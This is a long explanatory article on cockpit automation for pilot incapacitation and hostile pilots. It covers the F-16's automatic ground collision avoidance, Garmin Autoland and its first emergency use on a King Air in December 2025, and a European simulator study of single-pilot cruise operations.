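Berendsen counts six cases of murder-suicide by airline pilots since 1970, or about one every nine years. At today's traffic of tens of millions of airline flights a year, that rate would be roughly one in several hundred million flights. To save lives overall, even a lock-out that stopped every such attack would have to cause fatal accidents less often than that. Berendsen's count may be low, since investigators have not settled whether a pilot's intent played a part in some other crashes, but the standard would be hard to meet even if the true number were two or three times as high. MCAS contributed to two crashes in under two years on a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft. A lock-out that met Driscoll's target of one failure in a billion flight hours would probably save lives. But that would be hard to prove before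 installing it, and attacks are so rare that service experience could take decades to show a benefit.

A check on selected altitudes is much easier to defend than a lock-out. It would also catch crews who enter the wrong altitude by mistake, which happens far more often than deliberate crashes. If the terrain map were wrong, a pilot could still disconnect the autopilot. The check would not stop an attacker who can fly by hand. Giving it power over manual flight might stop one, but its designers would have to show that it almost never intervenes wrongly, including during emergency landings.

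Removing control from everyone in the cockpit is harder to justify. Extra pilots helped to save both flydubai 1073 and the Lion Air flight to Jakarta, using controls and switches that still worked for anyone who used them. If the reports of the damage are right, the flydubai relief crew landed an airliner with most of its rudder missing. Designers could hardly promise that an automatic landing system would work on an aircraft in that condition.

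## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

Most US Air Force F-16s carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in late 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and then hands control back. It works while the pilot is flying by hand and acts without waiting for the pilot's consent. It can perform only one manoeuvre, at almost the last possible moment, so its authority is far narrower than that of the proposed lock-outs against hostile pilots.

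The Air Force wanted automatic ground collision avoidance because pilots kept flying undamaged fighters into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. Fabara (2012), writing for Edwards Air Force Base, counts 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents on its page *Auto GCAS*. Some of the pilots were disoriented or concentrating on a target, and others had passed out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain.

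Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, that the technology worked by the early 1990s but the programme stopped because of misleading accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the data lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

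### From prediction to recovery

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's documentation for an open-source version, divides the software into a monitor and a controller. The monitor uses the aircraft's position, height, speed, heading, bank and weight to predict its path, including the path it would follow in a recovery. It then compares that path with the height of the ground below, taken from a stored terrain map. The comparison needs a margin because neither the map nor the measured position is exact.

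The system does nothing while a recovery would still clear the ground comfortably. When the margin is nearly gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. The software contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out.

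The system starts its recovery 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, this figure came from flight tests. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers then set the system to act later than a pilot would.

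Pilots can see when the system is about to engage. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, move towards each other and meet just before it does.

### The time left in a dive

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 55 degrees and 1,100 feet a second, or about 650 knots. It loses 900 feet of height every second. If its speed stays constant, the height it needs to pull out is:

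h = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), γ is the dive angle and n is the load in g. At 5 g, the pull-out loses about 3,800 feet of height. If rolling upright and building up the pull takes another second, the full recovery loses 4,700 feet. Starting 1.5 seconds early adds 1,350 feet, so the system would act about 6,050 feet above flat ground.

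At that moment the aircraft is nearly seven seconds from impact, but the recovery must begin within 1.5 seconds to prevent a crash. Asking the pilot for permission would use up that time. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, an FAA-sponsored study, note that the rules for airliners' traffic collision warnings allow pilots five seconds to respond. Asking earlier would leave enough time, but it would also interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

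The FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* argues that whatever put the aircraft in danger is probably still affecting the pilot, which is a more basic objection to asking the pilot. An unconscious pilot cannot answer, and a disoriented one may give the wrong answer. Older systems that only sounded a warning had the same weakness.

### The student pilot in May 2016

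In May 2016, a foreign student pilot was practising combat manoeuvres over the south-western United States, with an instructor in a second F-16. The student lost consciousness in a turn that reached about 8.3 g. The aircraft's nose dropped and it dived in full afterburner. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* and Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* give readings from the head-up display video.

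| Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 17,000 ft | not given | The dive begins |
| 12,320 ft | 587 knots | Instructor calls "2 recover!"; nose almost 50° down |
| 10,800 ft | 613 knots | Second call, two seconds later; nose 55° down |
| 8,760 ft | 652 knots | Third call, just under two seconds later; Auto GCAS starts the recovery |
| About 4,370 ft | not given | Lowest point |

The student woke as the recovery began and pulled back on the stick, briefly adding to the 5 g. The instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft until they watched the video after landing.

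The radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read 2,940 feet at its lowest. The ground was therefore roughly 1,430 feet above sea level, and Auto GCAS acted about 7,300 feet above the ground, well above the 6,050 feet in the example. The aircraft's true speed probably explains the difference. Before the recovery, the aircraft was losing just over 1,000 feet a second, more than the displayed airspeed implies, because airspeed readings run low in thin air. The same calculation with that descent rate gives about 7,400 feet. The timings are rounded and the one-second roll is a guess, so the close match is partly luck.

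### Why preventing a crash ranks last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. To do no harm, the system must not cause a loss of control or exceed what the aircraft and pilot can withstand. It must also not interfere when pilots fly low, attack ground targets or keep close formation.

The F-16's collision avoidance software switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on a false reading could fly a healthy pilot into the ground. Boeing's MCAS, by contrast, kept moving the tailplane in response to one faulty sensor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists other conditions that must block a recovery: landing, aerial refuelling, too little speed, an excessive angle of attack and the failure of any supporting subsystem.

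Auto GCAS ranks the pilot's convenience above survival because pilots can switch the system off. If it kept interrupting them, they would do so and lose its protection. Lockheed, the Air Force and NASA therefore put great effort into preventing nuisance activations, which are recoveries that a pilot considers unnecessary. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that pilots accepted a recovery if it was both timely and aggressive. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines "aggressive" mathematically. At least one control input must reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft passes closest to the ground, because the system acted too soon if a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough.

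### Overriding a recovery

Under the requirements, a pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery, turn the system off and choose a level of protection. Lockheed Martin confirms that the F-16 has a pilot override but does not describe the control. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also trigger a recovery themselves.

The system has no input that describes the pilot's condition, so that condition has to be inferred from timing. A pilot who is diving on purpose will normally have pulled up before the 1.5-second point, so reaching that point suggests that something is wrong. The recovery then goes ahead unless the pilot stops it, which protects an unconscious pilot without taking final authority from a conscious one.

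An unconscious pilot who moves is a harder case. The Lufthansa co-pilot pushed a rudder pedal and hit an overhead button during his seizure. The requirement for an interruption does not define which movements count. A separate switch would be harder to operate by accident than the stick, though a conscious pilot might take longer to reach it. The F-16 student's pull did no harm because it was in the same direction as the recovery. An arm slumped against the stick could push the other way, but there is little time for that to happen because the recovery lasts only seconds.

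If the pilot is still unconscious when Auto GCAS hands back control, the aircraft may dive again and need another recovery. Unlike emergency autoland, Auto GCAS cannot fly the aircraft to an airport and land it.

### Lives saved and pilots' trust

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher.

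The accidents that Auto GCAS fails to prevent are harder to count. The FAA VAIL Project says F-16s had no controlled flight into terrain in the first eight years or so after the system was fitted, but it provides no list of accidents to support this. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but according to Lyons and colleagues, that figure is a design target based on past accidents, so it does not measure performance in service. The conditions that block a recovery give a better idea of which accidents the system will miss, such as a misjudged landing.

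There is also little public evidence on nuisance activations. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, but those were planned tests. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35, say military users still expect some nuisance activations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a test squadron kept testing fixes for problems found in the field.

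Fighter pilots fiercely resisted the system at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an air safety investigators' society. Koltai and colleagues heard that some decision-makers believed ground collisions weed out weak pilots and that good pilots would not need the technology. To win funding, its supporters had to present it as an aid to combat as well as safety.

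Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto GCAS, to find out what changed pilots' minds. The absence of false alarms mattered most to them. They also valued the system's reliability in tests, the arrowheads that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery that matched their training. These pilots had helped develop the system and knew its engineers, so their trust is weak evidence of how a squadron pilot would feel when first using it.

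Trusting Auto GCAS too much would also be dangerous. A pilot could use the arrowheads to judge how low they can dive in combat, relying on the system to prevent a crash. The safety calculations assume that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

### Bringing it to civil aircraft

Many light aircraft have terrain warnings, but pilots often ignore or disable them because of needless alerts. LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify Auto GCAS for small aircraft with a single piston engine. Their company, Blackbird Aerospace, connected NASA software to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle and made 53 test flights totalling 61.3 hours. The system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

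A light aircraft cannot copy the F-16's escape, because its engine is too weak for a steep climb and certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. But it can turn tightly, so the FAA VAIL Project's civil design considers at least three escapes: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. LeClair and colleagues would let the system act with four to ten seconds left, because they assume the pilot is unaware and disoriented.

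The 737 MAX crashes showed that certifiers must also count the accidents a safety system causes. LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio for this:

risk ratio = (collisions outside the system's scope + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without Auto GCAS. With the system, 10 still happen because they fall outside its scope, 5 happen because it fails to prevent them, and it causes 2 new ones. The ratio is then 17 to 100, or 0.17. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement.

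Ordinary certification rules are written for flights that were safe before the equipment failed, and they would not allow a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe. LeClair and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict for a rescue, which begins when a crash is already likely. They would accept a one-in-1,000 failure rate if an average pilot would do worse from the same point. They propose much tighter limits on dangerous false activations, of one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 en route. Test flights alone cannot demonstrate such low rates, so manufacturers would need to simulate huge numbers of flights with randomly varied conditions.

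How thoroughly the software must be checked is also open to dispute. The FAA VAIL Project notes that the FAA requires the highest level of assurance, level A, for any system whose failure could be catastrophic. LeClair and colleagues argue for the less demanding level C in small aircraft. In their design, Auto GCAS sends commands to a separate autopilot that limits how sharply the aircraft can move, and the pilot can disconnect it. But they concede that a false activation could still be catastrophic if the pilot did not respond correctly. In clear daylight the pilot can see that there is no hill ahead, but in cloud the pilot has to check other instruments before deciding whether to disconnect, and a wrong decision could cause the crash the system is meant to prevent.

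Some existing limits would also have to change. Pilots of the Piper Cherokee, a common light aircraft, must switch off one Garmin autopilot below 800 feet except on an approach, which would rule out many low-level rescues. A broader legal problem is that aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for safety, while Auto GCAS overrides some of the pilot's authority without permission. LeClair and colleagues point out that the FAA has already certified light-aircraft systems that engage an autopilot automatically, including envelope protection and emergency autoland.

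## Garmin Autoland and the King Air landing of December 2025

Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737-300 flying from Larnaca in Cyprus to Prague via Athens, crashed in Greece on 14 August 2005 after both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the plane flying until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died. The F-16's Auto GCAS could not have saved them, because the 737 had to descend to breathable air and then land. Garmin, an American avionics maker, now sells a system for light aircraft and small jets that can do both.

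### Helios 522

Engineers had tested the pressurisation system the night before the flight and, according to Aviation Safety Network, reportedly left its selector set to manual. The outflow valves, which let air out of the cabin, were about a third open, so the cabin could not pressurise after take-off. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the official finding that the crew missed the selector's position in three successive checks. They also failed to identify the warnings that followed: a horn, a caution light and an indication that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped.

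The flight left at 09:07, cleared to climb to 34,000 feet, according to Cyprus Mail's *Human error cause of crash*. Recorder data described in FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* show that the cabin air thinned almost in step with the climb, so the people aboard lost consciousness gradually. The 737 followed its programmed route and then circled near Athens until both engines stopped, according to FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*. It hit hilly ground at about 12:03. AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) puts the crash site 33 kilometres north-west of the city's airport.

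The warnings came in time, but the two people meant to act on them were losing the ability to understand them.

### What activates Autoland

Anyone aboard can start Garmin Autoland by pressing a guarded button. The system can also start automatically after a long period without pilot activity, in unstable flight or when the cabin loses pressure, according to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

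On the King Air, a family of twin-engine turboprops, a message appears on a cockpit screen if nobody touches a Garmin control for 20 minutes. After another minute the message turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds it turns red, the chime sounds again and Autoland starts (King Air Magazine, 2023). A pilot who collapsed just after pressing a button could go undetected for more than 21 minutes. The Lufthansa co-pilot was alone for ten minutes, so the first message would not have appeared in that time, and the knobs and buttons he struck during his seizure might have restarted the 20-minute count.

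Autoland can also start after unstable flight. When the aircraft strays outside recommended limits, Garmin's stability protection pushes back on the controls, and pushes harder the further the aircraft strays. The pilot can overpower this force or switch it off. If the protection stays active for a prolonged period, the autopilot levels the aircraft, according to Garmin. If the autopilot then stays in level mode long enough, Autoland starts.

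Loss of cabin pressure first triggers emergency descent mode. By default, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, although manufacturers can choose other values. On the King Air, this mode works above 20,000 feet. Descending before starting Autoland makes sense because a pilot short of oxygen may recover within minutes in thicker air. If the Helios 737 had descended as it passed 20,000 feet, it would still have had most of its fuel.

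Accounts differ on what happens at the bottom of the descent. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* and Twin & Turbine (2019) say the system prompts the pilot and starts Autoland only if there is no response. The British notice doesn't mention a prompt and says Autoland starts unless someone has cancelled the emergency descent.

### From activation to engine shutdown

The system pauses before it starts to steer, and the pilot can cancel during this pause. It lasts up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic activation. Unless the ground is close, the aircraft then flies straight and level for 25 seconds to give controllers time to move other traffic.

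Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is shorter. It ranks them by weather, wind, runway length and whether there is a control tower. Only runways with a published satellite-guided approach qualify. The system is unlikely to choose a government airfield, an airport with a very steep approach, such as London City, or one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

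The planned route keeps at least 1,000 feet of vertical clearance until the final approach fix, the point where the last descent begins. If the aircraft arrives there too high, it circles to lose height. Satellite positioning guides it towards the runway, and a radar altimeter helps time when the nose rises for touchdown. Autoland also lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes along the centreline and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines. If the satellite signal disappears in flight, the aircraft flies straight and does not attempt to land until the signal returns.

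Autoland cannot detect other aircraft or vehicles on the runway. It may land against the flow of traffic, and it will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. Older software may choose a closed runway, while recent versions use digital notices to rule out closed airports.

*Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, claims that Autoland can follow instructions from TCAS, the system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. But the Civil Aviation Authority says Autoland will not respond to TCAS, and the FAA says the two are not linked.

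### Messages to passengers and controllers

Once Autoland is active, the cockpit screens switch to a layout for people who cannot fly. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* describes plain labels for speed and altitude, a simplified map and an instruction to keep hands and feet away from the controls. Later messages tell passengers to fasten their seat belts and, after landing, explain how to open the door. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* advises pilots to brief passengers on the system before they need it.

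The aircraft also sends the emergency transponder code, 7700, which marks it on controllers' screens. A synthetic voice broadcasts by radio on channels including 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency that pilots call "guard".

| Stage | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The pilot's last frequency | Mayday; emergency landing system active; stand by |
| Airport chosen | The pilot's last frequency | "Pilot incapacitation"; position, airport, runway and minutes to landing |
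| Rest of the flight | 121.5 MHz, every five minutes | Airport and runway |
| Within 12 nautical miles of the airport | Tower or local frequency, every 90 seconds | "Pilot incapacitation" and the updated landing time |
| After landing | Tower or local frequency and 121.5 MHz | Aircraft disabled on the runway |

The fixed text of the automatic messages includes the words "pilot incapacitation", whatever activated the system. The Civil Aviation Authority also tells controllers to assume a medical emergency on board. People in the aircraft can press a button to talk, but only on 121.5 MHz. The automatic messages stop while they talk and for at least 30 seconds afterwards.

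A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with one press of the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. The screen then confirms the cancellation and shows how to restart the system in case the press was accidental, according to a Garmin announcement reposted by 50SKYSHADES. Final authority therefore rests with anyone who can reach either button, including a pilot who is awake but too confused to fly.

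### The flight of 20 December 2025

The first complete use of Autoland in an emergency involved a King Air B200 built in 1984. A maintenance company had installed the system in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. On 20 December the aircraft left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 pm for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, with two pilots and no passengers.

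AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* gives the fullest account, including a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the cabin air is, had passed the safe limit. Autoland then selected the airport the crew was already flying to.

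The operator did not mention the pilots seeing a prompt after the descent. If the FAA's description applies to this aircraft, a prompt should have appeared, and the crew must have left it unanswered. Even if the British description applies, they had two minutes to cancel before the system began to steer towards the airport.

FLYING Magazine, citing CBS Colorado, reports that one of the pilots told air traffic control about the pressurisation problem. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, heard the automatic messages on guard, the emergency frequency. He then heard a man who sounded as if he was wearing an oxygen mask say that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure. The man made only a couple of calls.

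The tower controller described the King Air to another pilot as an aircraft without a radio. This may be because the talk button would have sent the pilot's voice to the emergency guard frequency instead of the tower's. On the tower frequency, the synthetic voice announced pilot incapacitation, a position two miles south of the airport and a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft flew a wide circle to the south-east before lining up. The controller cleared it to land on any runway, in case someone aboard could hear, and told another pilot that the airport was closed.

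The King Air landed at 2:19 pm, 36 minutes after take-off, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes a fire-service video showing the two occupants after they had climbed out unaided. Neither needed treatment.

### The decision to leave Autoland engaged

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots chose to leave the system on, monitored it and were ready to take over. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Townsley also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems, which meant the crew could not use only part of them. US rules allow a pilot in command to depart from normal requirements in an emergency.

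Many readers who commented on *Autoland Crew 'Consciously' Let System Take Over*, Niles's article on an aviation news site, were unconvinced. Several argued that two healthy pilots should have put on their masks, descended and landed by hand, as crews have always trained to do. One pointed out that controllers had to clear airspace and emergency services had to prepare for an unconscious pilot. Others asked why the crew did not at least taxi off the runway. Defenders replied that withdrawing a mayday halfway through could have caused more confusion, especially if the pilots did not yet know what had failed. None of these commenters had an official role in the case.

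Some readers doubted that the cabin had lost pressure, because the aircraft flew again the next day. AIN reports that this flight, to Oklahoma City, was at 11,000 feet. That is unusually low for a King Air but low enough to fly without cabin pressure, so it fits the operator's account.

Townsley's reasons are strongest for the first part of the flight, when the crew were in cloud near high mountains, with masks on and an unexplained failure. They had good grounds not to disturb an autopilot that was flying correctly. The same reasons explain less well why nobody cancelled Autoland later, when a single press would have let the pilots speak to the tower normally and land by hand. The pilots may still have been in cloud, or may have thought that a late change of control was riskier than letting the system finish.

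The FAA said at the time that it was investigating, and the NTSB was deciding whether to investigate (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). Neither agency appears to have published a finding since.

### No way to report that the pilots were well

Autoland sent information to the pilots, the tower, nearby aircraft and Garmin, which receives a satellite message whenever the system activates. The system could receive very little information in return. The pilots could cancel Autoland, which would have shown that someone was awake but would also have ended the automatic flight. They had no button to signal that they were conscious and wanted it to continue, so the synthetic voice kept announcing an incapacitation that had not happened.

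ABC News, heise online and Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* all had to revise reports based on the false automatic message. In Colorado, the message probably did little harm, because controllers would have cleared the area anyway for an aircraft that was landing automatically and could not avoid traffic or take instructions. But if a vehicle had blocked the runway, for example, they might have handled the flight differently had they known that two pilots could take over.

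The voice could easily give a more accurate message, announcing that an automatic landing was under way and that the crew's condition was unknown. A second button could change the message to say that a pilot was awake and monitoring. Designers would have to decide how far to trust that button, since a pilot short of oxygen can feel well and press it. The button would therefore be safer if it changed only the message and left the automatic landing running.

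In 2024, a King Air C90A pilot suffered a fatal cardiac arrest in flight, an emergency closer to Autoland's intended purpose. A passenger landed the aircraft safely, according to AIN's *NTSB* (September 2026). The message "pilot incapacitation" would have been true on that flight, and with Autoland the passenger could have pressed one button instead of landing the aircraft. But King Air Magazine lists Garmin's retrofit only for certain King Airs in the 200, 300 and 350 series, not for the C90A.

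### A growing fleet and little experience

Garmin (2026) announced in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 250 of these aircraft received it as a retrofit. The system was first certified in May 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600, and is now available on more than 15 models.

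Four of those models gained approval in 2026. Two, the HondaJet Elite II and the Embraer Phenom 300EV, are the first twin-engine jets with the system. The other two, the Pilatus PC-12 PRO and the Epic E1000 AX, are single-engine turboprops. The PC-12 PRO has both American and European approval (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). The E1000 AX has activation buttons throughout the cabin, which would help passengers who could not easily reach the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Garmin expects approval on three Cessna Citation jets and the Beechcraft Denali in 2027.

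Autoland has seen little real-world use even as the number of equipped aircraft has grown. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded real-world activation. Garmin more narrowly calls the Colorado flight the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". IFATCA describes an earlier activation in September 2024, when an unidentified object hit a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas. Autoland came on twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft himself.

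Garmin has made many test landings with Autoland, which provide much stronger evidence that it can land an aircraft than a single flight would. But Autoland has not yet rescued anyone whose pilot was unable to fly, since two qualified people were watching it throughout the Colorado flight.

### Why airliners do not have it

When an airline pilot falls ill, the other pilot can take over. Many King Airs fly with only one pilot, so automatic landing adds much more protection to them than to airliners.

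Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, but only with a crew in charge. The pilots choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the flaps and landing gear, and the landing usually depends on a precise radio beam from the runway. An emergency system for airliners would have to do the pilots' tasks too. It would also need long runways, and many of those are at the busy airports that Garmin's system tends to avoid. A single small aircraft closed Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, and a false activation near a major hub could disrupt hundreds of flights.

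Some airliners, including the Airbus A350, can make an emergency descent automatically. According to IFATCA, if the A350's cabin loses pressure and the crew does not react within 15 seconds of the alert, the autopilot takes the aircraft down to about 10,000 feet, or higher where the terrain requires it. If the aircraft is following a programmed route, the autopilot also moves it about three nautical miles to the right of that route. The aircraft sends the emergency code 7700, but it does not choose an airport or land. On a flight like Helios 522, the descent might give the pilots a chance to wake up, but if they did not, there would still be nobody to land the aircraft.

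Airbus has tested technology for the remaining steps. In January 2023 its research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, announced trials of a demonstrator called DragonFly on an A350-1000. The trials included an automatic diversion after a simulated incapacitation, automatic landing and help with taxiing. One aim was to let airliners land automatically at airports without the usual ground equipment. DragonFly was a research project, and airlines cannot buy the complete system. European researchers have studied the separate problem of detecting that a pilot is unfit, on flights with one pilot in the cruise.

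Airbus also leads SOLO, a European project on how air traffic control should handle an airliner whose crew is incapacitated. Its partners ran simulations at the end of 2025, including one that tested closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away. Controllers' representatives wanted the aircraft to take the fastest route to the airport, even if that meant leaving its flight plan. Advisers to the project have also suggested a dedicated transponder code for pilot incapacitation, with a highlighted label on the controller's screen. If a healthy crew could not change that code without switching off the automatic landing, the code could repeat the false message from Colorado, and controllers would find it even harder to doubt.

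## The European study of one pilot in the cruise

Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) is a proposal to let one airline pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Aircraft manufacturers took the idea to EASA, the European regulator. EASA commissioned a study led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, with its German counterpart DLR. In June 2025 the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots.

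Under eMCO, briefing the second pilot becomes a safety function. The second pilot in an ordinary cockpit already knows the route, the weather and the state of the aircraft and can take over at once, but under eMCO that pilot is asleep elsewhere. If the pilot flying collapses, a person or a machine has to notice, wake the second pilot and explain what has happened, even though the only person who knows the recent history of the flight may be unconscious.

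### The proposal

European rules require two pilots on airliners that have jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), one of them may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before flying again. The longest flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns. eMCOs are intended to allow long flights with fewer pilots, and each eMCO segment would last 120 to 150 minutes.

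A segment could begin only with the autopilot on, no significant failures, and no difficult weather or airspace ahead. If any of these conditions was no longer met, or the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would abort the segment and call the other pilot back.

Single-pilot operations, in which only one pilot is aboard, are a separate and more distant idea. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989 as a warning. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot aircraft. Under eMCO a second pilot is aboard, so the outcome depends on how quickly that pilot can help.

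### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The 18 pilots were all men, and most flew for western European airlines. The captains had between 11,500 and 22,500 flight hours. In every run, the captain went to rest and the other pilot, usually a senior co-pilot, flew alone. That pilot had to decide when to call the captain back.

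The captains stayed awake. A researcher took each one to a briefing room or a coffee bar and returned him to his seat two to three minutes after the pilot flying pressed the call button. To imitate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the captain was not allowed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, but he could study the displays and listen to a briefing.

Each crew flew two scenarios. In the first, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called about a dizzy passenger ten minutes into the segment. At 20 minutes the passenger was unconscious, at 30 he was stable, and at 35 a doctor on board wanted to land immediately. Meanwhile, strong crosswinds closed Lisbon, the most obvious airport to divert to. The researchers gave the closure notice to the pilot flying while the captain was away, so the captain would learn of it only if someone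 told him or he found the notice.

The second scenario was set on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, at the edge of the North Atlantic. One of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated, which was a clear reason to abort the segment. As the captain sat down, the other system began losing fluid. The aircraft then depended on its electrical backup, although the autopilot still worked. The pilot flying had to work through the failure checklists alone.

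Pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10 on a standard NASA questionnaire. A second questionnaire measured situation awareness, or how well a pilot grasps what is going on, using this formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how complicated and changeable the situation is, and supply is how much attention the pilot has for it. The highest possible score is 70. The table gives typical ratings across the crews.

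| Rating | Medical, one pilot on duty | Medical, both on duty | Hydraulic, one pilot on duty | Hydraulic, both on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, pilot flying | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Awareness, pilot flying | 39.0 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Awareness, returning captain | 49.6 | 48.3 | 46.9 | 38.6 |

Most pilots found the medical emergency easy to handle alone. The hydraulic failures were much harder, but workload ratings varied widely. Two of the nine pilots flying rated their workload 10, the maximum, and two rated it 0. Several said that the A350's automation had been crucial and that the same failures would have been harder to handle on an older or less automated Airbus.

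Oddly, the captains' awareness scores were higher than those of the pilots who had been in the cockpit all along. The formula probably explains part of this. A captain who is only watching reports little demand, which raises his score whether or not he has missed something. He also cannot mark himself down for missing an airport closure he does not know about. Niedermeier and Buch doubted that the scores were fully meaningful.

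### Mistakes and corrections

The crews' actions are more informative than their self-ratings. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying picked a diversion airport before the captain was formally back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed it. One pilot flying chose Lisbon after missing the notice that it was closed, and discovered the mistake while briefing the captain. In another crew, the returning captain missed the same notice and initially chose Lisbon.

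Every pilot flying carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly. But one accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because a second alert sounded. He attributed the mistake to workload. Three crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the runway. By that calculation, only London had a long enough runway, and it was about an hour further away. The aircraft's display, however, showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the crews left out the reversers as a precaution or by oversight.

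In the medical scenario, four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until the doctor asked to land. Those who called early generally had less to do, because the captain could share the planning. Several participants said that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain for what might be nothing.

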